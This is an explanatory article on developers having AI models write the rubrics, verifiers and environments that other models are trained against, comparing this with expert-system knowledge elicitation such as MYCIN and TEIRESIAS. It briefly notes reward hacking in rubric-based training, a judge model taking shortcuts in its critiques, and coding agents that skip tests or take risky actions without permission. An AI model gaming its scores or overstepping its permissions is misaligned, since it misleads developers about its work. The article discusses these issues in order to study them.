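# Risks of letting one AI system write the specification another is trained against

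## What does it mean for one AI to write another's training specification?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Later, developers set the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it so that the kind of behaviour that scored well becomes more common. Scoring requires a standard for what a good answer is. In mathematics the standard can be the known result, and in programming it can be a set of tests. A parent's medical question has no answer key, so somebody has to write down what a good reply would contain. Developers increasingly have another AI model write this description.

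Having one AI write another's training specification is new, but the problem of turning what someone knows into rules for a machine is fairly old. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed human specialists to build *expert systems*, programs that give advice by applying the specialists' knowledge as rules. They then discovered that the rules had gaps, failed outside familiar cases, and contained errors that went unnoticed until something went wrong. We can use that history to judge the newer practice.

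### The four parts

The *author model* is the AI system that writes the standard. What it writes is the *specification*: whatever states what the trained model should do and serves to score or shape it. The *judge* is the model or program that decides whether an output meets the specification, and the *trainee* is the AI system that learns from the result. (Papers usually call the trainee the "policy" and often call the judge the "verifier".)

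A specification can be a list of principles that applies to every conversation, a suite of software tests, code that computes a score, or a *concept set*, which is a list of human-readable features through which a model has to reach its decision. Much of the recent research concerns *rubrics*. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to a prompt, and each *criterion* is usually a yes-or-no question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and defines the criteria as explicit, organised, separable from one another and possible to check independently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats principles and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. Developers fix the principles before any prompt arrives,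 while a rubric adapts such criteria to one prompt.

In training on a medical prompt, the author model reads the prompt and writes a rubric for it, sometimes with help. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, a strong language model writes the rubric using a reference answer that stands in for an expert's supervision. The trainee then writes several answers to the prompt. For each answer, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric's criteria, and returns a yes or a no for each criterion. Simple arithmetic turns those verdicts into one number, the *reward*, which a training algorithm uses to adjust the trainee.

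The judge reads the text the author model writes and passes only a number to the trainee. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained medical and science models this way in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the models saw only the prompt, not the rubric that determined their score.

Different companies' models can fill the different parts. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes the rubric and GPT-4.1-mini supplies the verdicts. Other work, such as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), uses the name "reward model" for the author model and the judge together. The single name is convenient, but it can hide that a good rubric may be paired with a bad judge, or the reverse. Judges also vary. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models, using the same medical answers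 and rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%, almost entirely because Qwen3-30B-A3B passed criteria that the panel failed.

Cost is part of the appeal of using an AI author. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and heard that most training tasks, each consisting of a prompt and its grader, cost between $200 and $2,000. One researcher also worried about how to make sure the contractors who write these tasks weren't just using language models. Some specifications that developers buy as human work may therefore have been written by an AI without anyone disclosing it.

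### How a score changes a model

Training by scores is called *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm updates the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies become more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same prompt. In *Rubrics on Trial*, the trainee makes eight attempts at each query. When their scores differ, an algorithm of this kind makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. Barber and Denain point out that if every attempt gets the same score, whether the answers are all excellent or all terrible, the model learns nothing about which approach works better.

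*RubricArmor* (2026) gives the goal in its standard form. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $s(x,y)$ for the score:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the highest average score over prompts from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$ and the trainee $\pi_\theta$'s answers to them. Shan and Shao add a penalty that grows as the trainee drifts away from a fixed reference model, which keeps training from changing everything at once. Apart from that penalty, the score is the only part of the formula that contains information about what the developer wanted.

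### The rubric reward, with numbers

Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the score from a rubric as follows. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge's verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

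The reward's numerator adds the weights of the desired criteria the answer met to the absolute weights of the undesired criteria it avoided. The denominator is the sum of all the absolute weights, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks what to do for a two-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea. An invented rubric for this question, with the judge's verdicts on two answers, might look like this:

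| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends small, frequent sips of oral rehydration solution | +6 | yes | yes |
| Lists the signs of dehydration that call for urgent care | +5 | yes | yes |
| Asks how long the illness has lasted | +3 | no | yes |
| Recommends loperamide, an anti-diarrhoea drug unsuitable for small children | −6 | no | yes |

The absolute values of the weights sum to 20. Answer A earns 6 and 5 for the criteria it meets, and another 6 for leaving out the drug, so its reward is 17/20, or 0.85. Answer B meets all three desired criteria but recommends the drug, so it gets 14/20, or 0.70. Training would push the trainee towards answers like A. A polite refusal would get 6/20, or 0.30, because an answer earns credit for avoiding the drug even if it offers no help.

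Other papers calculate the score differently, which can change what the trainee learns to prefer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a standard version in which a violated negative criterion subtracts its weight, the divisor includes only the positive weights, and any score below 0 becomes 0. Answer A then gets 11/14 (about 0.79) and answer B gets 8/14 (about 0.57), the same order as before. But the refusal and an answer that only recommends loperamide both get 0, so the trainee would have no reason to prefer the useless answer to the harmful one. The formula of Mahmoud and colleagues gives the refusal 0.30 and the loperamide answer 0.

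*RubricArmor* weights all criteria equally and takes the fraction passed. If the last criterion is reworded as "does not recommend loperamide", answers A and B each pass three out of four and tie at 0.75, so the score no longer reflects the difference a doctor would care about most. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead marks some criteria as essential, and an outright failure on any of them sets the whole reward to zero. If avoiding the drug counted as essential, answer B would receive a reward of zero.

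The arithmetic is therefore part of the specification, and in these papers the researchers chose it, whichever model wrote the criteria. Parts of a formula can also go unused. In the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every weight is positive, so the half of their formula that rewards avoidance has no effect.

### Expert systems, and MYCIN in particular

MYCIN, which a Stanford group began building in the early 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotic to give a patient with a bacterial infection. Doctors at the time prescribed these drugs badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the project's book, cites a hospital study in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of such treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. The decision is also hard because a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium, and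 a very ill patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to choose a drug on partial evidence.

The main parts of an expert system are a *knowledge base*, which holds facts and rules, and an *inference engine*, which applies them to a case. A *rule* is an if-then statement. Under MYCIN's RULE036, roughly, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, at strength 0.6, that it belongs to the group bacteroides. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which ranges from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the conditions are themselves uncertain, MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among them and weakens the conclusion to match. The knowledge base grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

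MYCIN worked backwards from what it needed to find out. To identify an organism, it fetched all the rules with conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. It treated any unknown condition as a new goal and fetched the rules for that. When the rules ran out, it asked the doctor, and if the doctor didn't know, it ignored the rule that needed the answer. In a sample consultation reproduced by van Melle, the patient is a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. After some fifty questions, the program lists four probable organisms and recommends gentamicin, which covers all four, at a dose based on body weight. At any question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply.

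MYCIN's rules came from doctors. Getting an expert's knowledge into explicit form is called *knowledge elicitation*, and the person who does this and writes the result as rules is a *knowledge engineer*. Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician, supplied most of the early medical knowledge. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, combined it with ideas from computer science. Usually the expert stated a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer converted it into a rule in the programming language LISP. Shortliffe had a working prototype early on, so he could quickly show Cohen and Axline what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives this as an important reason for the project's early success.

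### The two arrangements side by side

A rubric resembles a knowledge base because both break a skilled person's judgement into small written pieces. MYCIN's RULE036 and a rubric criterion about rehydration look much alike on paper. The judge most resembles the inference engine, since both apply the written pieces to a particular case. The author model does the knowledge engineer's job and much of the expert's. The trainee has no counterpart in MYCIN.

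That missing counterpart points to one of the two main differences, which is that MYCIN executed its rules and a trainee does not. As van Melle explains, the body of each rule was a runnable piece of LISP, so the conclusion followed whenever the conditions held, and a programmer who wanted different behaviour could change or delete the rule. Mahmoud and colleagues put their medical trainee through 12,519 prompts, five times over, and the rubrics changed its parameters without becoming a part of the model that anyone could look up or remove. Training also puts the specification under pressure, because reinforcement learning finds answers that score higher against it, while no part of MYCIN looked for ways to satisfy RULE036.

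The other difference is where the knowledge comes from. MYCIN's came from people who treated infections, and Shortliffe could go back and question them. An author model's comes mostly from text. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes large language models as another way to capture knowledge, alongside the hand-coding used for expert systems. Senator says the models' knowledge is extensive and easy to access, but uncurated, possibly inaccurate, and stored in a mass of parameters that people can hardly examine.

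In the newer arrangement, human experts may help evaluate the trained model instead of writing its specification. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3.5-9B was trained on automatically generated rubrics, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Physicians' criteria were then used to score the model's answers to prompts it had not trained on. At every checkpoint, it scored higher than an identical model trained on a rival generator's rubrics. This result favors one machine-written specification over another, but doesn't show how either would compare with rubrics physicians had written for training. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also judged the final test, so any blind spots it had during training would have been present there too.

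## How does an AI system write a specification?

An author model that sees only a prompt often writes rubric criteria that are generic or have little to do with the answers models actually give. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this "rubric drift" in *RubricHub*. Most production methods therefore give the author model extra material, such as a good answer, or two answers and a note of which is better. Any human expertise in the specification usually comes from this material.

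### From a question and a reference answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts from existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the science ones, both working from reference answers. Each rubric was to have 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check without outside knowledge. The author model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for these labels at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They then used the rubrics in training without filtering them.

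One of the medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (40 × 65 × 0.3) but recommends only about 150 at first, because a rapid correction can cause complications. The rubric has seven criteria, two of them essential. One requires the formula, and the other requires a recommendation of about 150. A doctor who recommended 100 would probably fail the second. The rubric therefore applies the reference answer's judgement whether or not it is right. The reference answers came from experts or from stronger language models, so humans may also have contributed less than it appears.

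GPT-4o-mini then judged a small trainee, Qwen2.5-7B, against these rubrics. The researchers also trained the same model with a judge that had no rubric and marked each answer from 1 to 10. Compared with this baseline, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Because those questions are multiple-choice, a resemblance between the training rubrics and the test can't explain the smaller gain. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, without using the hand-chosen weights.

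A second experiment separates the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the trainee's answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
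| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer adds 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric adds another 4.2. The AI-written and human-written rubrics score so similarly that the paper treats them as comparable. This is a good result for the AI author, because the human-written rubrics came from HealthBench, as did the test. But the AI author worked from reference answers. Without them, six author models produced scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised its result by 3.5 points, about twice as much as replacing it with GPT-4o, the best of the six.

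The models that wrote the rubrics seem to have been least useful at predicting mistakes. Removing all the pitfall criteria, which describe likely mistakes, left the score unchanged at 37.2%. *Rubrics as Rewards* suggests that writing good pitfall criteria often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

### From ranked answers

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues give the author model a prompt, two or more answers and their order of preference, and have it write criteria that explain the order. Comparing the answers shows the model how a good answer differs from a slightly worse one, which a single reference answer does not show.

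In one example, the prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The author model wrote a "hard rule" that the answer should put the original sentence in the negative, and two "principles", one of which is to preserve the sentence's meaning and intent while negating it. The rejected answer arguably satisfies the hard rule, so the principle is needed to tell the two apart.

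To filter the rubrics, the same model used each rubric it had written to pick the better answer in each pair, and the researchers compared its picks with the known preferences. They discarded the rubric if fewer than half of the picks were right, and they also dropped each pair on which the pick was wrong. A prompt with only two answers has only one pair, so one wrong pick was enough to discard its rubric. The finished collection covers 35,700 prompts. The researchers used it to train a small model that writes rubrics from the prompt alone, and another that judges answers by them.

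This check has value, but a rubric can pass it for the wrong reason. If the preferred answer is longer, a criterion that rewards detail will pick it whether or not the detail is correct. The preference also doesn't always come from a person. For the science and medical prompts, open models wrote the candidate answers and two reward models ranked them. The rubrics in these two fields, where one would most want an expert's opinion, therefore explain the preferences of other AI systems.

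The trained pair of 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 on benchmarks that test whether a judge can pick the better answer. The best alternative of similar size scored 61.7. The same base model scored 57.7 with prompting alone, so training on filtered examples evidently improved its judging.

### A collection of 110,000 rubrics

Li and colleagues built a three-stage pipeline that needs no human once it is running, and used it to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat.

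In the first stage, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write a rubric separately. Each model receives the prompt, an example response and 13 rules for good rubrics. For instance, each criterion should assess only one thing, and the rubric should cover implicit requirements as well as explicit ones. In the second stage, a model merges the rubrics, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Using several authors is meant to make up for what any one of them overlooks. In the third stage, a model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement to handle edge cases within a given running time. The rules limit a rubric to 25 criteria, but the finished medical and writing rubrics average more than 30.

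The researchers measured what each stage contributes by training a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, on the medical rubrics. Before this training, the model scored 22.8 on HealthBench. Training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step raised the score to 60.9. Adding the rules and example responses raised it to 63.8, merging several authors' work raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. The single-step rubrics thus accounted for 38.1 of the 43.4 points gained.

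Another comparison kept the prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced their rubrics with new ones from this pipeline. The HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. But GPT-4o wrote the old medical rubrics and much stronger models wrote the new ones, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pipeline.

After a further round of training, in which the model first imitated GPT-5.1 answers that scored well on the rubrics, it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. That is impressive for a model of its size, though HealthBench grades by rubric and the model was trained to satisfy rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 58.5, below GPT-5's 85.7.

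Li and colleagues trained only on criteria with positive weights. Including penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attributed to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. The loperamide criterion in the earlier example would also have been dropped, unless the author model had phrased it as something to achieve. So the judge's weaknesses can determine what goes into a specification. People also graded 940 criteria, and a 30-billion-parameter judge agreed with them closely, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90. But agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion belonged in the rubric.

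### Principles written while judging

The author model can also choose its criteria after the trainee has answered. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, self-principled critique tuning, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek. One model acts as author and judge. It reads the prompt and the candidate answers, writes a few principles for that case, criticises each answer against them and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

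Asking GPT-4o to write its own principles didn't help it judge answers. On a difficult set of chat comparisons, it picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with its own. The figure rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, improved from 59.1% to 64.0% on the same set with its own principles, and reached 68.0% with the filtered ones. So models can write useful principles, but they don't reliably do so without some outside signal.

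The training provides that signal. In a first phase, the model writes principles and scores for answers whose correct ranking the researchers already know, and they keep the attempts that got the ranking right. They also discard prompts on which every attempt succeeded, as too easy. Reinforcement learning follows. If $S_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and answer $j$ is the one labelled best, the model's own reward is

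$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every other answer } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula has no term for the principles, so a sensible principle and a silly one earn the same reward if the right answer ranks first. The researchers saw a version of this problem when they revealed the best answer in advance to get more usable examples. The model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. To reduce the effect of a bad set of principles, they have the model judge the same answers many times, writing new principles each time, and then add up the scores.

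DeepSeek has since used the trainee as the judge for tasks that are hard to check automatically. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models, which output only a number, with rubric-guided training in which the trainee learns to judge and to answer together. The company reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations.

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter trainee writes the rubric for each part of a task and scores its own work. Its average success rate was 72.3%, compared with 73.1% when Kimi, a much stronger model, wrote the rubrics and did the scoring. When the researchers also trained the small model's rubric-writing against verified outcomes, its success rate reached 74.8%. These tasks have outcomes that a program can verify, unlike a parent's medical question.

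### Tests, reward code and whole environments

In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots. Models now also write the task, its tools and the program that checks the result. This approach suits training *agents*, models that use software to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent needs an *environment* to practise in, such as a code project or a simulated booking system.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the procedure in unusual detail. Given a category such as travel planning, an agent collects data from the internet into a database and writes a set of tools for using it. It then invents a simple task and writes one Python function to solve it and another to verify the solution. If the solution fails verification, the agent changes either function until it passes. The agent then makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools if necessary. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempts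 each task up to 100 times, and the developers keep those it solves at least once. This left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

One of these tasks asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants, and with spending rules that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. One rule applies at 800 yuan or more, another from 500 to 800, and a third from 200 to 500. A 500-yuan hotel falls under two rules and a 150-yuan hotel under none, so if the database contains such hotels, the verifier has to implement a choice that the request doesn't specify. The same agent wrote the request, the verifier and the solution. If it misunderstood the task in the same way throughout, the solution would still pass the verifier.

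The tasks are hard. On a sample of 50, the model used to create them succeeded 12% of the time, and the best closed model reached 62%. Developers want a low success rate on difficult tasks, but a verifier that rejects good answers would also lower it.

The same report's 24,667 coding tasks have a firmer basis because the standard of success comes from each project's history. Each task uses a real problem from a public software project, the fix that the project adopted, and tests for that fix. DeepSeek keeps an environment only if the fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none that passed before. The AI mostly works on getting each project to run.

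By September 2026, DeepSeek had divided the production of coding tasks among several agents (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). One agent examines a project and designs a task, including what to test. Another builds the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector reviews their attempts for errors, tests that don't match the instructions and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes the faults, and the task goes back for another inspection. The raw material includes work sessions from employees and partner organisations, so people contribute real problems even though they don't write the tests. DeepSeek also trains the model to construct better tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of critical flaws, but describes this ability as still far from perfect.

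Other developers use similar loops. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a judge agent checks that instructions, solution, environment and verifier are consistent, repairs defective tasks and rejects weak tests. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) starts from invented personas. A model works out how each persona would do a job and builds imaginary tools for it. The tasks deliberately leave out information that the trainee has to ask for. The largest of these collections is *SynthTools* (2025), with 79,925 tasks in 6,800 environments. A language model simulates the output of its tools, which are not working programs.

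### What people still write

People often write the general document, and models produce the specific material from it. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people wrote the principles and a model applied them. Chen and colleagues count the method among the early efforts to turn unstated ideas of quality into explicit criteria.

Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains at length how Claude should behave and why. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, is its main author, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and supplied some first-draft text. Claude models also do much of the work of turning the constitution into training material. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, they write conversations in which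 the constitution might be relevant, write responses that fit it, and rank possible responses.

A document like this can instruct a model to weigh honesty against kindness, but someone still has to decide what that means in a particular conversation. That decision can be made in advance, as in a rubric for a medical prompt, or after the fact, as in a ranking. In both cases, humans set the general aims and a model decides how to apply them most of the time. *RubricHub* divides the work in the same way on a smaller scale, through its 13 rules.

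Experts can also edit what a model proposes. For *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), researchers showed o3 and Claude Opus 4 records of coding agents at work and asked which patterns of behaviour distinguished successes from failures. Domain experts then repeatedly merged overlapping suggestions, split broad ones and tightened the definitions until the list settled at 24 features, including faults such as skipping tests and taking risky actions without permission. This roughly reverses the roles in older knowledge engineering, where Cohen and Axline stated medical knowledge for a programmer to formalise.

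### The case for an AI author

Experts can't write specifications at the scale developers now use. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, which was a large project. The medical part of *RubricHub* has nearly 30,000 rubrics averaging more than 30 criteria each, or roughly 900,000 criteria. Using one list for every prompt would reduce the work, but *Rubrics as Rewards* got worse results with a fixed list of generic criteria than with rubrics for individual prompts, because the fixed list missed what each prompt required. If good training needs a separate rubric for every prompt, developers need tens of thousands of rubrics.

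The measured gains are also substantial. DeepSeek used conventional training algorithms for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and attributes "essentially all" of the improvement from this stage of training to better synthetic tasks and environments. This is the company's own account, but it fits the rubric experiments, where changing only the specification moved scores by many points. The evidence that AI authors can match human ones is narrower. It comes mainly from the HealthBench comparison above, which used one small trainee in one field and supplied reference answers.

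*SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that writes tasks for agents operating a computer, each with a Python function to judge the result. An accepted task costs between $0.93 and $1.01 and takes under four minutes. Even allowing for large differences between the tasks, that cost is far below the prices that Barber and Denain heard from their interviewees. It includes three kinds of automatic checking. Of these, removing the language model that reviews each task caused the largest fall in the share of judge functions that run. With all the checks in place, 94.5% of the functions run, but a function that runs can still reward the wrong behaviour.

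## What did expert-system builders learn about getting knowledge out of experts?

Builders of expert systems spent most of their time getting specialists' knowledge into the program. The Stanford researchers had met this problem with DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. One early version stored the atomic weight of carbon inside code called WEIGHT, so a programmer had to change the code whenever a new element or isotope turned up. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, describes putting such knowledge into programs as an obvious bottleneck. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, made "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" a standard phrase in the field. His 1977 paper, *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, presented the work of overcoming this bottleneck as a separate craft called knowledge engineering.

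Storing facts and rules apart from the code solved the WEIGHT problem, but it helped less than the MYCIN group had hoped, because the slow part was the conversation with the expert. Tom Gruber, who wrote a doctoral thesis on this bottleneck in the 1980s, says in *Knowledge Acquisition* that it was the main reason expert systems never became common. Companies preferred databases, which hold only tables of facts and are much easier to build and maintain.

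### From practice to rule

Turning an expert's knowledge into a working program took several stages, and each introduced its own kind of mistake. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, described these stages while building ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating cancer patients. The expert first learns the field through study and practice, and may learn it incompletely or incorrectly. The expert then has to put this knowledge into words. *Knowledge Engineering* warns that the vocabulary experts use with a novice is probably too poor for expert problem-solving, so some detail is likely to be lost at this stage.

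Next, the knowledge engineer turns the expert's words into rules. A doctor who knows little about computers and an engineer who knows little about medicine can easily misunderstand each other, and often neither notices until the program makes a mistake. Finally, whoever types in the rules can misspell something. Software could catch the misspellings, and rule checkers could find some gaps and contradictions, but neither would catch a misunderstanding that produced a well-formed, consistent rule.

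The MYCIN group had also assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others. Some experts worked better with similar rules in front of them, largely because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor for a rule by itself. It was easier to say that one piece of evidence was stronger than a second and weaker than a third. An author model has the same difficulty when it gives a criterion a weight of 5. When it writes a rubric for a single prompt, it usually has no others to compare it with.

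### Ways of asking

Knowledge engineers settled on a small set of techniques in the late 1980s, and Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) found the set little changed a decade later. In a *structured interview*, the engineer asks specific questions, mostly prepared in advance. In *protocol analysis*, the expert thinks aloud while solving a problem, and the engineer extracts rules from the transcript. In a *card sort*, the expert puts items into groups, names each group and states the basis for the grouping (Fincher 2005, *Making Sense of Card Sorting*). The expert may then sort the same items again in a different way. In *laddering*, the engineer starts from one concept and keeps asking what kinds of it there are and how to tell them apart, until the answers form a hierarchy. In a *repertory grid*, a related technique, the expert rates items on scales they have named themselves.

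For a long time there was little evidence about which technique worked best. Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987), in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, tested three on the task of choosing lighting that makes faults visible in industrial inspection. The three were a structured interview, a card sort and a version of "twenty questions", in which the engineer infers the expert's rules from the information the expert asks for. The interview and twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. Two engineers separately wrote rules from the interview and twenty-questions transcripts, and their rules agreed slightly more often for the interview. A smaller share of the rules from twenty questions could be used in the finished program.

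The researchers then posted the agreed rules to the expert, who marked each one as right, wrong or needing change. She accepted a similar proportion of the rules from each of the three techniques. This is a fairly weak test, because an expert can recognise a rule as sensible without ever using it, and the rule may still give the wrong answer on a factory floor.

Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) ran a larger comparison in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, testing the structured interview, protocol analysis, card sorting and laddering in two fields, with eight experts in each. Protocol analysis was the least efficient, although knowledge engineers commonly used it. All the tasks involved classifying things, so the results may not carry over to planning or design. Whether a technique is automated seems to matter less than which technique is used. In *A comparison of sorting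 techniques in knowledge acquisition*, Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of knowledge produced by two manual sorts and a computerised one.

In a further study in the 1990 paper, Burton and colleagues put people who knew nothing about a field through knowledge elicitation, and these people produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. This is the most useful result for judging AI authors, because it suggests that a set of rules can look reasonable without containing any expertise, and that a non-specialist reader may be unable to tell.

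### Why experts could not just state their rules

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called what people know but cannot put into words, such as how they recognise a face, *tacit knowledge*. Much medical skill appears to be tacit. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reports that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. The explanations they did give could be so slow and tentative that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey's explanation is that the steps between evidence and conclusion stay the same from patient to patient, so an experienced doctor has no reason to go through them each time.

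A confident explanation can also be false. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 psychology paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, presents evidence for this. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation come up with a reason that would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing their own thinking.

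Knowledge engineers were slow to allow for this. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the techniques, found that builders often put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' claims about how they solve problems.

One experienced practitioner, d'Agapeyeff, disagreed that experts are hard to question. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* draws on about 2,000 knowledge bases built with one company's software, and reports that a willing and confident expert "will exhaust any knowledge engineer". In an early trial, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions. They concluded that they could agree on draft rules, though the drafts were far from complete. The software company sold tools for this kind of work, and d'Agapeyeff admits that the evidence of success is mostly anecdotal.

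The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because d'Agapeyeff also thought that written accounts of how people decide are often rationalisations. In this view, experts are fluent only under steady prompting, and preferably while they are working on a problem. When a new combination of circumstances made a prototype go wrong, the expert would immediately state a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. Some of these rules would be hard to find in a book. For example, one program dealt with a law that reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000. An expert at the bank would treat an estate of £5,200 the same way, since the bank's safeguards covered it well enough.

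### Correcting a wrong answer

Randall Davis had earlier built TEIRESIAS, a program based on this kind of prompting that let a doctor correct MYCIN's rules without going through a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) contrasts two ways of asking for a rule. One is to ask what the program should know about the patient. The other is to show the expert a case the program got wrong, with all the facts and rules it used, and ask what the expert knows that would have avoided the mistake. The second question is much easier to answer.

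In Davis's worked example, MYCIN concludes that a patient's blood infection is probably due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria are missing. TEIRESIAS first traces the *Pseudomonas* error to RULE184, which suggests *Pseudomonas* for certain bacteria if their category is unknown. The expert says the rule is correct but MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays two rules that could have identified it and marks the condition on which each failed. One, for example, applies only to infections that patients catch in hospital. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied here, which means a rule is missing.

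By this point TEIRESIAS has narrowed its request to a rule that would put this patient's organism in the category Enterobacteriaceae. The expert types one in English, giving that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 if the patient has a primary infection of the blood and the sample came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS at first misinterprets both conditions, and the expert corrects it. The program then compares the new rule with existing rules on the subject and finds that they usually also mention where the organism entered the body. It suggests the gut, based on the patient's record, and the expert accepts. When MYCIN runs the case again, the new rule corrects three errors by removing *Pseudomonas* and adding the two missing bacteria.

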